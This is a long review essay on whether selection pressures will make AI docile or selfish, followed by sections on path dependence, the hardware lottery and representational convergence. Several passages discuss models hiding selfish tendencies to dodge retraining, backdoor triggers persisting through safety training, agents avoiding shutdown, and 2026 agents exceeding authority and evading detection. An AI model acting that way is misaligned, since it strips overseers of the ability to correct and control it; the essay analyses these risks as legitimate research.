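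Competition might still force companies to breed dangerous AI against their own wishes. Boudry and Friederich reply that two other risky technologies, aviation and nuclear power, became safer in competitive industries. Airlines compete partly on safety, and an airline that neglects it can lose customers and lawsuits. Pan Am went bankrupt partly because of settlements over the 1988 Lockerbie bombing, which exposed failures in its security. Nuclear power now causes very few deaths per unit of energy. Regulation, liability and public opinion made safety profitable in both industries.

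They admit that AI is harder to regulate than either. Engineers know how a reactor fails and can guard against each kind of failure, whereas a general-purpose AI could do harm in many ways that nobody has listed. They reply that AI's wide range of uses also requires a wide range of tests, none of which would favour selfishness. They seem right about what the tests are meant to do. But airline passengers want safety because their own lives are at risk, and it is less clear that people who buy AI will pay for protections that mostly benefit strangers.

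### What training selects

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, seems to have arrived at the domestication comparison independently. In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025), he asks what selection acts on. In biology, it acts on whole organisms. Every ancestor of every living animal survived long enough to reproduce, so self-preservation had to come before everything else, and animal intelligence evolved to serve it.

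In AI development, gradient descent favours weights that reduce error on the training tasks, and researchers keep network layouts that learn efficiently, training procedures that work reliably and data that lead to the behaviour they want. Nothing in this process scores a system on whether it continues to exist. Unlike an organism that fails to reproduce, which contributes nothing to later generations, a half-trained network that performs badly still provides the gradient that improves it.

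It is often unclear what entity would survive. One AI product may call on dozens of models, each of which starts for a small task and then stops. Many copies of a system can also share updates based on what all of them have encountered. In these cases, knowledge carries over from one version to the next without any individual surviving. Drexler concludes that AI will by default have what he calls responsive agency, meaning that it applies its intelligence when someone gives it a task and has no aims of its own between tasks.

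Drexler allows for exceptions. Language models learn from text by people who want to live and gain power, so they can reproduce behaviour driven by those desires when something in the context prompts it. Goal-directed behaviour can also come from economic pressure or from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for what it does. Drexler thinks developers can correct tendencies of this kind more easily than drives that evolution built a whole organism around.

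His argument is strongest for weights during training, where Hendrycks's is weakest. It is less conclusive about the market, where companies do keep some designs and drop others, and it barely covers agents that work on long tasks. If an agent is rewarded only for finishing a task, and being switched off would prevent that, training could reward it for avoiding interruption even though nobody put survival in the objective.

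Drexler worries that breeding will succeed too well. Social media companies selected their algorithms for engagement, and the algorithms produced it, along with addiction and polarisation. Even AI without desires could weaken people's judgement in a similar way if developers select it to please people.

### Where the disagreement lies

The Price equation divides change in a trait into selection among variants and change during transmission from one version to the next. This division helps show where the two sides disagree. The relevant trait here is docility, meaning how readily a model accepts correction.

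Suppose half the models on the market score 0.7 for docility and half score 0.5, for an average of 0.60. The more docile ones turn down some profitable requests, so each leaves 0.8 copies on average, while each of the others leaves 1.2. Selection alone would lower the average score to (0.8 × 0.7 + 1.2 × 0.5) / 2 = 0.58. But developers retrain each new version before release, which raises its score by 0.03. The average therefore rises from 0.60 to 0.61, even though the market favours the less docile models. These numbers are invented, and small changes to them would reverse the result.

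| Assumption | Selection | Transmission | Change per release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docile models leave 0.8 copies, the others 1.2 | −0.02 | +0.03 | +0.01 |
| Competition is fiercer: 0.6 copies against 1.4 | −0.04 | +0.03 | −0.01 |
| Retraining works only on the docile half | −0.02 | +0.012 | −0.008 |
| Nobody retrains | −0.02 | 0 | −0.02 |
| Customers prefer docile models: 1.2 copies against 0.8 | +0.02 | +0.03 | +0.05 |

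When retraining adds 0.03, docility starts to fall once the less docile models leave more than 1.3 copies for every 0.7 from the docile ones. Under the original market, docility falls if retraining adds less than 0.02.

Hendrycks expects something like the second row. Boudry and Friederich expect the last, or at least the first, because they think buyers and regulators want obedient systems and developers will correct any disobedience that remains. Drexler's argument mostly concerns the transmission column, since gradient descent changes models between one release and the next. The third row is a problem for all of them, because if the least docile models are also the best at appearing docile, retraining misses the ones that need it most.

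The equation has no separate term for foresight. *Spread of the cycles* associates the equation with any population whose earlier mix of types largely explains its later mix, a broader class than populations under natural selection. A breeder and a pack of wolves can produce the same covariance. Foresight affects the result only by changing the values in the equation, so calling AI domesticated doesn't tell us whether the result is positive or negative.

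### The exchange of 2026

Müller and colleagues think the comparison with domestic animals is falsely reassuring, although their breeder and ecosystem scenarios closely match domesticated and feral AI. Boudry quotes their objections and answers most of them in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*. He later sent a shorter version of it to the journal that had published their paper.

Müller and colleagues object that the comparison assumes one breeder in charge. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy and modify them, and users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which versions spread. They think this looks more like ecology than animal husbandry. Boudry replies that domestication has nearly always worked this way. Thousands of farmers and dog owners, many of whom had no plan, produced the crops and breeds of medieval Europe. He adds that breeders with different tastes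 select for different traits, which makes it less likely that all AI will turn into one selfish type.

That is a good answer to the claim that AI in general will become selfish. It is less reassuring about the danger, because a single dangerous breed could be enough to cause harm if it can copy itself. People with very different tastes may also reward the same trait without meaning to. For example, banks and hospitals both keep software because it is difficult to remove, though hardly anyone wants that trait.

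Müller and colleagues also point out that selection continues after a model leaves its developer. The developer may select for docility, but a platform that uses the model may then select for engagement or for getting past filters, and criminals may select for the ability to attack. Boudry says that people are still doing the breeding, as tobacco companies did when they made cigarettes more addictive. He also resists calling the results selfish. People breed cocker spaniels because they like floppy ears, he argues, so there is no need to say that the dogs' genes manipulate people into breeding them.

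He is right that blind selection isn't responsible here, but the objection applies to breeding too. A model that people have bred to get past filters would be better equipped to escape control, whether or not anyone intended it to.

A further objection is that people can judge complex AI only by its outward behaviour, or phenotype, because they don't understand its inner workings. Boudry answers that breeders have always been in that position. They changed dogs for thousands of years without knowing anything about genes. Boudry and Friederich had already conceded that AI engineering might be returning to such methods, and had noted that these can go wrong, since potato breeders sometimes produced poisonous varieties by reactivating a dormant gene.

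The comparison with breeding understates the problem of rare failures, which is what worries Müller and colleagues. A breeder who misses a rare fault in a dog has one faulty dog, whereas a laboratory that misses one in a model may release a system that fails many times a day. Suppose a model does something disastrous once in a million tasks. A laboratory that tests it on 100,000 tasks has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing no failure (e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.90). If customers then give the model ten million tasks a day, it will fail about ten times a day.

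Their main objection is that selecting AI for cognitive ability, unlike selecting cows for milk, may weaken people's control over it. In terms of the Price equation, greater ability could both make selection favour less controllable models and make retraining less effective. Boudry answers that chess programs have become vastly better than any human player without becoming harder to control. He thinks a desire to dominate can come only from deliberate programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection.

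The chess example proves little, by Boudry and Friederich's own account. They say a chess program has no conception of what it is or how people trained it, and they expect developers to build systems that do, because those will be more useful. Such a system could work out what its breeders are looking for. Boudry and Friederich reply that an AI would hide its selfishness only if it were already selfish, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. But Drexler suggests that it could also come from the human behaviour that models learn to imitate. If a model picked up a selfish tendency that way, hiding it well would protect it from retraining, without any need for a long history of blind selection.

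Boudry treats such imitation as a reason for calm. Müller and colleagues say that language models already deceive and that hidden triggers for bad behaviour can persist through ordinary safety training. Boudry thinks much of the apparent deception is storytelling, in which a model given a scenario about a rogue AI continues the story, just as it will declare its love in a romance. Developers also retrain models that behave badly, and he cites a post by Will Rinehart arguing that competition has pushed companies towards better alignment, since newer models score better on alignment tests. Better scores are encouraging, but they too measure outward behaviour, and an agent can commit a real break-in while acting out a story about one.

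### The July reply

Müller and colleagues replied in the same journal in July 2026. They stood by the objection about outward behaviour, and added that developers face a trade-off between making AI useful and keeping it controllable. More broadly, they argued that policy should be cautious and address the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion, since some experts think AI could cause society to collapse. They acknowledged that models' ability to copy themselves, shown in tests, did not result from evolution, but said it could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin.

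Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, objects that caution can also do harm. For example, opposition to nuclear power led countries to burn more fossil fuel, and the air pollution killed people. He allows that catastrophic and irreversible risks may deserve a special rule. He also doubts that expertise in machine learning qualifies anyone to say what a system needs in order to have goals. Biologists use "deception" for false signals that help the deceiver survive or reproduce. He argues that a deployed language model gains no such benefit, because fooling people doesn't affect its future copies.

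This goes too far. If a developer trains the next version on users' ratings, and users rate a flattering falsehood above an unwelcome truth, the falsehood does affect later versions. The feedback is weaker and less direct than it is for a moth with false eyes on its wings, and developers can interrupt it, but it exists wherever developers decide what to keep based on people's approval.

Boudry nevertheless supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. He thinks some AI will probably go feral eventually, by accident or through malice, and that it would be very hard to eliminate. He expects a long arms race rather than a catastrophe, because hackers and antivirus companies have fought for decades without either side winning outright, and parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. The comparison with parasites holds as long as feral AI depends on people for electricity and repairs.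 An AI that no longer needed them would be a competitor, and competitors sometimes eliminate each other. Boudry mentions the large animals that early humans helped to wipe out, though he points out that feral AI would also have to compete with domesticated AI.

One of his readers distinguishes feral from wild. Feral dogs still wag their tails because they descend from animals that people bred, and AI that escaped would likewise start with the traits its developers gave it. How long those traits lasted would depend on selection. In the invented example, average docility falls by 0.02 per generation without retraining. At a constant rate, it would drop from 0.60 to 0.30 in 15 generations, which could take centuries for an animal but days for software.

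Escape from human control need not lead to blind selection. Boudry and Friederich ask why an AI far more intelligent than people would leave its development to chance when it could design its successors. The AI's foresight would then set the direction instead of people's. This is plausible for a single AI. If many such AIs competed, selection would still operate among them even though each might plan its successors carefully, as it does among companies that all have plans.

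### Agents that exceed their authority

In 2026, AI agents acted beyond what people had authorised. Readers of *What Does AI Want?* raised one such incident with Boudry, and one reader described the agents' efforts to avoid detection as a form of self-preservation and replication.

An escaped AI would undergo feral evolution only if it produced a line of copies outside human control, with inherited differences that affected which copies lasted. An agent that starts a hundred temporary copies of itself to finish a job has reproduced in a sense, but it leaves no such line if all the copies stop when the job ends and the next version comes from the laboratory.

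Failed training is a more likely explanation when an agent had learned to get results by any available route. This would be domestication going wrong in the way Drexler fears, because the developers would have rewarded the behaviour they got. Some incidents may fit neither explanation. If someone gives an agent the wrong target or leaves a supposedly closed network open, the agent may cause harm while doing roughly what its training and instructions led it to do. Investigators can tell these cases apart only by examining what the agent learned, what its instructions were and whether any altered copies persisted.

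Such incidents weaken one of Boudry's reassurances, that AI systems will sit there impassively if nobody asks them anything. That may be true, but people now ask agents to do long, complicated tasks, and an agent can escape while carrying one out.

### The language of species

Words like "feral" and "escape" may mislead. In *Darwin in the machine*, Nugen examines how researchers use evolutionary language in evolutionary computing, artificial life and writing about existential risk. She argues that this language encourages people to picture AI systems as separate, autonomous individuals, sometimes even as a new species, and that researchers who use it borrow ideas from biology without the debates that surround them. Because these pictures affect how the public understands AI, she wants researchers to say where the analogy stops and to work with other disciplines to correct misunderstandings.

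The criticism applies to the domestication view as well as to its rivals. Unlike a dog, which has one body, a chatbot may be a changing collection of models, and talk of taming suggests a creature that already had a will of its own before anyone tamed it. People who say that AI "evolved" a habit of flattery also leave out the company whose training procedure rewarded it. But Nugen's point is about how people describe AI, and a misleading description doesn't make the process safe. A program that copies itself with inherited changes would be under selection however people described it.

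### What remains in dispute

Hendrycks, Boudry, and Müller and colleagues all think that AI reproducing without human control, with inherited variation, would be dangerous. They disagree about how close AI is to reproducing this way, and about whether ordinary competition could produce dangerous traits before then. According to Open Forum, Müller and colleagues also accept that catastrophe is less likely while people keep a breeder's control over AI.

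If Boudry and Friederich are right, AI will become more obedient and more pleasing as developers improve their methods, and it will divide into kinds as different as guide dogs and fighting dogs. Most of the harm will come from traits that somebody wanted. Whether AI shares human aims will depend on which humans do the selecting and how well they can tell which traits they are getting. The view includes no dates, and it leaves AI's course more open than determinism does, since breeders can change their minds.

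Better measurements could settle much of this. The records of descent that Rana and Singh propose would let researchers estimate both terms of the Price equation, by comparing how many descendants docile and less docile models leave and how much each new version differs from its parent. Researchers would have to measure docility with tests that developers had never trained on, or the scores might reflect practice. If docility on such tests kept rising as models became more capable, the objection about intelligence would be much weaker. If more capable models needed ever more retraining to stay equally docile, Boudry's confidence would look misplaced, even if every model were still in its laboratory.

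## The view that AI's path could have been different

AI developers, much like animal breeders, have to start with what earlier generations left them. Nearly all of today's leading models are large neural networks that learn by gradient descent, and most run on chips descended from video-game hardware. Contingency theorists think accident had a lot to do with this, because early choices became hard to reverse, a pattern economists call path dependence.

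### How a small lead becomes permanent

In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, the economist W. Brian Arthur (1983) imagined an island where many people get cars at about the same time and nobody cares which side of the road to use. The more drivers keep to one side, the better that side becomes for everyone else, so before long they all drive on it. Nobody could have predicted which side, and an event as small as a dog running into the road might have decided it.

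In Arthur's model, two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. People choose between them one at a time, in random order, and keep what they chose. Half prefer A and half prefer B, but both technologies improve with use. In the economic historian Douglas Puffert's version, each person initially values their favourite at 10 and the other at 8. Every ten adoptions of a technology add 1 to its value.

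At first people take their favourite, so A's lead over B goes up or down by one at random. But once A is more than 20 adopters ahead, even people who prefer B do better with A, so everyone chooses A from then on. B can win in the same way. One of them is bound to get far enough ahead eventually, which takes 441 adoptions (21²) on average. Arthur calls the result lock-in.

Merit still affects the outcome in this model. If A's supporters valued it at 4 more than B instead of 2, B would need a lead of 41 to win them over, while A would still need a lead of only 21. A's chance of winning would rise from one half to 41/(41 + 21), or about two in three, but it would still lose in about one history in three.

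None of this happens if a technology gets worse as more people use it. Hydroelectric power becomes more expensive once engineers have dammed the best sites, so any lead it has over other power sources tends to shrink. In Arthur's model, two competing technologies of this kind end up with equal shares, whatever order adopters arrive in.

An urn of coloured balls shows how much early chance can matter. The urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same colour. The chance that the first two draws are both red is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The chance that both are black is also 1/3, which leaves 1/3 for one of each. More generally, any particular order of r red and b black draws has probability r! b! / (n + 1)!, where n = r + b, and there are n! / (r! b!) such orders. Their product is 1/(n + 1), so every possible number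 of red draws is equally likely. Over many draws, the share of red balls settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1.

Most of the uncertainty disappears early. Before the first draw, the final share of red has a standard deviation of 29 percentage points. Once the urn holds 70 red balls and 30 black ones, the final share will probably be close to 70 per cent, with a standard deviation of less than 5 points. Mathematicians call this a Pólya urn. Unlike Arthur's model of adopters, it rarely gives one colour nearly everything. In a more general urn, the chance of adding a red ball can depend on the current share in any way, and some versions do give one colour nearly everything. According to *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (2025), three groups invented the general version independently, one of them made up of Arthur and two colleagues.

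The urn also shows how hard it is to work out from results what caused them. Suppose somebody picks a coin whose chance of landing red is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, then tosses it repeatedly. Every sequence of red and black has the same probability as it has with the urn. The coin's long-run share of reds was fixed before the first toss and the urn's was not, but nobody can tell the two apart from the results. *Inferring cumulative advantage from longitudinal records* (2023) proves more broadly that for any model in which success comes from talent, there is a path-dependent model that makes the same predictions about careers over time. The success of neural networks therefore can't show by itself whether they were the best method or merely got ahead, so one has to look at how they got ahead.

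### Can people see lock-in coming?

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected to Arthur's conclusions because people can look ahead. They used an example from Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) in which everyone has the same tastes. Technology A is worth 10 to its first adopter and gains 1 for every ten adoptions, while technology B starts at 4 and gains 3. The first person chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the next person, so everyone keeps choosing A. Yet after 30 adoptions, B would have been worth more to newcomers than A with the same number of adoptions. Liebowitz and Margolis replied that a company that owned B would foresee this, sell B below cost for a while and make its money back later.

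The cost of doing this depends on when the company starts. If nobody has adopted either technology, the company has to compensate the first buyer of B for a shortfall of 6. The shortfall shrinks to zero by about the twentieth buyer, so the total is roughly 60. If A already has 90 adopters, a new buyer gets 19 from A. B then starts 15 behind and needs 50 buyers to catch up, which costs about 375. In both cases the company must also know that B will improve this quickly, and Puffert points out that nobody could have known this in the usual historical examples.

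A locked-in technology may also be nearly as good as the alternative. The QWERTY keyboard is the most famous example of path dependence. Typing schools taught it, offices bought it for the trained typists, and more typists then learned it. But the studies that Liebowitz and Margolis preferred put the Dvorak keyboard's advantage over QWERTY at 2 to 6 per cent at most. If Dvorak had won, office life would have been much the same. An accident in AI's history could likewise have locked in a method for decades without much effect on what AI can do.

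### The hardware lottery

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) applies this way of thinking to AI. Hooker says an idea wins the hardware lottery if it succeeds because it suits the hardware and software that happen to be available, rather than because it is better than its rivals.

Neural networks lost this lottery for decades. Training one consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers, which involves a huge number of small calculations that could all happen at once. The central processing unit (CPU) of an ordinary computer is good at following complicated instructions one after another, and deep networks, which have many layers, overwhelmed the narrow channel that carries data to it from memory. Some engineers built parallel computers in the 1980s, but most of those machines suited symbolic AI, in which programmers write knowledge as logical rules. The machines also had no consumer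 market to pay for their development, and the maker of the best known, the Connection Machine, went bankrupt. The programming languages that AI students learned, LISP and Prolog, were also good for logic but awkward for neural networks.

Computer games changed this. A graphics processing unit (GPU) performs many simple calculations at once because a screen has many dots to colour, and people who wanted better games paid for better GPUs. In the 2000s, researchers found that the same chips could train neural networks. Hooker shows the difference by comparing two papers. In 2012, Google used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

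The success of neural networks then led chip-makers to build processors specialised for multiplying tables of numbers, which gave the networks a further advantage. This is Arthur's mechanism of increasing returns. Hooker suggests that it may have held back the capsule network, a design meant to recognise an object even when it is rotated, which ran reasonably well on CPUs but very badly on the specialised chips. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) gives the more recent example of text diffusion, which produces a passage by refining a rough version of the whole instead of adding one word after another. Chips designed for currently popular methods could hold it back even if it would be better in the long run.

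Researchers don't depend entirely on chip-makers' decisions, however. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that they write algorithms for hardware that doesn't exist yet, so that manufacturers have a reason to build it. Hooker estimated that a new chip costs 30 to 80 million dollars and takes two to three years to develop. That was far more than a university department could afford, but a large AI company can afford the risk. Liebowitz and Margolis thought foresight and money would prevent bad lock-in. AI now has plenty of money, but foresight is harder to get because, as Hooker concedes, nobody can easily tell whether a failed idea would have succeeded on other hardware.

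Her main example also ends with neural networks succeeding. It is good evidence that unsuitable hardware can delay an idea, but it doesn't show that a better idea was permanently abandoned. Such an idea would be hard to recognise, because nobody would have spent decades improving it.

### From backpropagation to the transformer

Backpropagation, the central algorithm of modern AI, did not depend on any one person. It computes the slopes needed for training by working backwards from a network's error to find how much each weight contributed to it. Hooker dates it to 1963 and lists reinventions in 1976 and the 1980s. By 1989, Yann LeCun and colleagues had combined it with the convolutional network, which looks for the same small patterns in every part of an image. Most of the ingredients for the later breakthrough were then in place, more than twenty years before it happened.

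But better chips alone could not have saved all of those years. If ordinary processors double in power every two years, a chip that runs neural networks F times as fast brings a result forward by 2 × log₂F years. A tenfold advantage would save less than seven years. Simply comparing Google's 16,000 cores with four GPUs suggests a 4,000-fold advantage, which would save 24 years. The true saving is probably well below that, since when thousands of cores work together, each is idle much of the time until others finish. At the same rate of doubling, ordinary processors improved about 3,000-fold between 1989 and 2012. Researchers in 1989 also had no internet full of pictures and text for training neural networks.

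In 2012 a network called AlexNet, trained on two GPUs at the University of Toronto, won a contest to label photographs with an error rate of about 15 per cent, against 26 for the runner-up. Within a few years nearly everyone in the field had switched to deep networks. Other groups were close behind AlexNet or even ahead of it. Dan Cireşan and colleagues in Switzerland had already published good results from deep networks on GPUs in 2010 and 2011. Without AlexNet, the switch would probably still have come, a year or two later.

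The transformer is a better candidate for an accident. A team at Google introduced this design in 2017, and nearly every large language model now uses it. Earlier language networks were mostly recurrent, meaning that they read a passage one word at a time and had to finish each step before starting the next. The transformer relies on attention, which calculates how much each word matters to every other. It can process all the words of a training passage at once, and GPUs are good at this kind of parallel work. Attention already existed as an addition to recurrent networks, so somebody else might have dropped the recurrence. But if the cheap chips of 2017 had been good at long sequences of steps instead, researchers would have had much less reason to try removing it.

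Language models were not the obvious way forward in the mid-2010s, when DeepMind and OpenAI both put a great deal of effort into agents that learned by playing games. Language models overtook these agents partly because billions of people had put text online for reasons unrelated to AI. If fast chips had arrived before the web, more of AI might have grown out of games, simulations and robots.

The table gives judgements about what would have followed if each of these things had not happened. They can only be rough, because nobody can run the experiment.

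| What might not have happened | Date | Method | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| One particular invention of backpropagation | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Cheap graphics chips | Perhaps 5 to 20 years later | Other methods stay ahead for longer | Unclear |
| AlexNet | A year or two later | Little change | Little change |
| The transformer | Perhaps a few years later | A different kind of network | Probably similar abilities |
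| Huge amounts of text online | Unclear | More learning from games and simulations | AI that resembles people less |

### Evidence that different routes lead to the same place

In *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Rich Sutton (2019) drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same history. He argued that over 70 years, general methods that use more computation have beaten methods that rely on human knowledge of a subject, because computation keeps getting cheaper. Researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision all tried to build expert knowledge into their systems, but large-scale search or learning eventually did better in each field.

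Sutton's cases don't all depend on the same hardware. The machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997 used specially built chips, while statistical speech recognition was developed on ordinary processors. The lesson therefore doesn't seem to be a side effect of the GPU. It leaves open which general method succeeds, though, and a method can only use computation in the form that chips provide. Hooker and Sutton could both be right if cheap computation made large-scale learning likely and the kind of chip determined which version of it came first.

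Regularities in how networks improve also suggest that the version matters less than the scale. Researchers at Baidu reported in 2017 that error fell as a power law as they added training data, in translation, image recognition, speech recognition and language modelling alike. Better designs lowered the curve but didn't make it steeper. In 2020, a team at OpenAI found a similar law for language models as computation grew,

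error = a × C^(−b),

where C is the computation used in training and b was about 0.05. Ten times the computation then cuts the error by about 11 per cent. A rival design that is 10 per cent worse at every scale can catch up by using 6.7 times as much computation (1.1^20). If budgets double every year, this puts it less than three years behind. But designs can differ by more than a constant amount. In the same study, older recurrent networks kept up with transformers near the start of a passage and fell behind later in it.

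### Do different models come to see the world alike?

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) make perhaps the most ambitious claim about convergence, that neural networks are all moving towards one statistical model of reality. A network turns each input into a long list of numbers, called its representation, and inputs it treats as similar get similar lists. Even models trained only on text and models trained only on pictures seem to be growing more alike in which things they represent as similar.

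Huh and colleagues mainly compared models using a set of photographs with captions. For each item, they found the ten closest items according to the vision model and the ten closest according to the language model, then counted how many appeared on both lists. With 1,000 items, two unrelated models would share about 1 per cent of these neighbours by chance. Larger and better language models shared more neighbours with vision models, but the share reached only about 16 per cent. Huh and colleagues left open whether this means strong agreement partly hidden by noise or weak agreement with much left to explain.

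Later work has narrowed the claim. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger and colleagues (2026) corrected for the high similarity scores that large models can get by chance. They shuffled the items so that those in one model no longer matched those in the other, and measured how much similarity remained. As *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) summarises the results, the correction largely removed the rise in similarity with model size from measures that compare the whole arrangement of items at once. Larger models still overlapped more in which items they placed closest together, but the distances between those items did not converge in the same way.

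The correction may be flawed. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that the trend in one measure of the whole arrangement, centred kernel alignment (CKA), can disappear because of how the correction handles scores from the best-matching layers. They conclude that wider convergence remains an open question and regard shared neighbours as a weak kind of agreement.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with between 1.5 and 72 billion weights and found that training made them less alike. Their similarity score on CKA was 0.864 before training, when their weights were still random, and 0.612 afterward. Much of their resemblance therefore came from having the same kind of design. The similarity that remained was greatest in the stages that process the input, and on hard problems where the models' reasoning failed. CKA is one of the measures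 in dispute, so the exact scores may be unreliable. But if the transformer was an accident, any similarity that comes from sharing it is a result of that accident and doesn't show that all routes to AI converge.

Researchers also still disagree about what the models would be converging on. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, across model designs and even between models and the human brain, but reports no consensus about what they are converging on. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that some of the apparent agreement may be spurious correlation. The brain is an appealing comparison because no laboratory designed it. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) derives a test from the convergence hypothesis, which predicts that larger models and those trained on several kinds of data should match brain activity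 more closely. But the comparison isn't fully independent, because language models learn from text that people wrote.

### Rivals that keep catching up

Different laboratories' models are also about equally good, which is a simpler kind of convergence. The research organisation Epoch AI combines more than 50 benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, becoming the first of 17 models to take the lead between then and June 2026. These models typically led for about seven weeks. The top two models in June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 161.3 and 161.0, a gap much smaller than the uncertainty in either score.

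The figure of 17 overstates how often the lead passed between companies, because Epoch counts models, including successive leaders from the same company. For example, OpenAI's o1 replaced its o1-mini in the lead, and its GPT-5 replaced its o3-pro. Some of the changes are also within the margin of error. Even so, no company has kept a long lead over the others since GPT-4.

Models whose weights anyone can download aren't far behind either. Epoch AI estimates that the best of them have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026; its earlier estimate was three months. The gap varies with the task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months in cyber security and about seven on a test of understanding furniture assembly.

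A company can quickly reproduce a result that it could not have reached first. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that an open model took more than a year to match GPT-4. The first highly capable open reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, came only four months after OpenAI showed with o1-preview that the approach worked. DeepSeek had to work out much of the method for itself, but it knew that it could be done. Short lags are good evidence that no company's secrets are essential once a result is public, but weaker evidence of how long the result would have taken if nobody had gone first.

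### Why agreement between laboratories proves little

The laboratories are closely related. Google published the transformer, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's three creators, co-founded OpenAI. Most companies train on much of the same public text, and many buy chips from Nvidia. Because the laboratories did not develop their systems independently, the similarity of those systems is weak evidence about whether history could have gone differently.

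A standard formula gives an idea of how little. If the results of n laboratories have a correlation of ρ with each other, their average is only as informative as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent laboratories. With six laboratories and a correlation of 0.8, this comes to 1.2. Adding more barely helps, because the number can never exceed 1/ρ, or 1.25. The value of 0.8 is a guess, but any high correlation has the same effect.

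In the urn analogy, the laboratories are all drawing from the same urn. Once it holds 70 red balls and 30 black ones, everyone who draws from it will get red about 70 per cent of the time, and they would agree just as closely if it had settled at 30 per cent red. Finding out whether 70 per cent was inevitable would require several urns, each filled from the beginning. The *Anolis* lizards are limited as evidence in the same way, because they had similar ancestors.

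Some of the evidence for convergence still carries weight because it is more independent than the rest. The inventors of backpropagation worked years apart. Sutton's four fields had different experts, different data and, for a long time, different hardware. Both cases support the claim that large-scale learning was likely to win. By contrast, the close race since 2024 began after everyone had adopted the transformer. It is some evidence that AI's path from that point was predictable over a few years, but it is no evidence about how the field got there.

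### What looks robust and what looks accidental

Large-scale machine learning looks robust, meaning it would probably have arrived by many routes once computation became cheap. The use of highly parallel chips also looks robust, because learning from a lot of data involves many calculations that can happen at once. So do broad abilities such as recognising images and translating languages, because people wanted them long before anyone knew how to produce them.

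The dates look much more accidental, and deep learning's might have differed by up to a couple of decades. The transformer and the identity of the leading companies also look much more accidental. The use of human writing as the main source of training may be the accident with the largest consequences. Models trained on it pick up human concepts and manners, along with some human vices. An AI trained mainly by winning simulated games could be equally capable and much stranger.

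On this view, AI's course depends on whether returns keep increasing. As long as every success brings more money, software and specialised chips to the same approach, rival approaches will look worse than they are, and a small subsidy will not make them competitive. Early decisions about designs, data and safety standards should therefore have large effects, even if little thought went into them, and should become harder to change each year. If the gains from further specialisation level off, several approaches could share the market, as they do in Arthur's model when returns stop rising. Change may also come suddenly when cheap new hardware happens to suit a neglected idea, which forecasts based on the current method's progress would miss.

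On this view, whether advanced AI will share human aims could depend on accidents that have already happened, such as which texts were easy to collect, and a poor choice could persist after everyone regrets it. The view does not imply a date for advanced AI or settle whether it will share those aims.

The best test of contingency would be a capable research programme cut off for many years from other countries' papers, staff and chips. If it still arrived at something like a transformer trained on human text, the case for contingency would be much weaker. A more practical test is to give a neglected method, such as text diffusion, its own chips and a large budget. If it still fell behind after several generations of improvement, the hardware lottery would explain less than Hooker thinks. If it quickly overtook the transformer, that would raise the question of which other methods the field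 had abandoned too early.

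## Would evolution produce intelligence again?

Biologists can rerun small pieces of evolution, which nobody can do with the history of AI. If evolution was always likely to produce intelligence, determinists have a precedent for thinking that AI would have arrived whatever anyone did, but if human intelligence was a fluke, the precedent favours contingency theorists. Some writers on AI also argue that because evolution produced intelligence without foresight, engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too.

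### Gould and Conway Morris

In *Wonderful Life* (1989), Gould imagined replaying the tape of life. He thought that even a slight change to an early event would send evolution in a completely different direction. *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) quotes him as doubting that "anything like Homo sapiens would ever evolve again", even in a million replays.

The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris drew the opposite conclusion from the history of life: "the evolutionary routes are many, but the destinations are limited". There are only so many good ways to see, swim or fly, so lineages with different starting points repeatedly evolve the same ones. His article *Evolution* (2010) extends the argument to microbes. Bacteria and archaea, two ancient branches of single-celled life, independently evolved a motor-driven tail for swimming, and both include species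 adapted to extreme heat and very salty water. Conway Morris thinks intelligence is another of these destinations and is nearly inevitable on a planet like ours.

Gould and Conway Morris disagree less than it seems, because Gould was talking about a particular species, humans, and Conway Morris about a way of life. A replay of evolution might produce no humans, or even no apes, but still produce some animal that makes tools and plans ahead. Kelly makes much the same distinction between the light bulb in general and Edison's particular bulb.

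### Twelve populations of bacteria

In 1988, a year before Gould's book appeared, the biologist Richard Lenski started a small version of the experiment that Gould thought nobody could perform. He founded twelve populations of *E. coli* from a single clone and gave them all the same limited supply of glucose. Each day his laboratory moves one hundredth of each population to fresh liquid, where the bacteria double six or seven times before the glucose runs out. Every 500 generations, the laboratory freezes samples, which researchers can later revive. By 2018 the experiment had run for more than 65,000 generations, which would take humans over a million and a half years.

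All twelve populations grow faster than their ancestor, have larger cells and are much fitter under the experiment's conditions. Useful mutations appeared in many of the same genes, though rarely at the same letter of DNA. But half the populations evolved much higher mutation rates, many split into two or more coexisting types, and the twelve now differ considerably in how well they grow on other foods.

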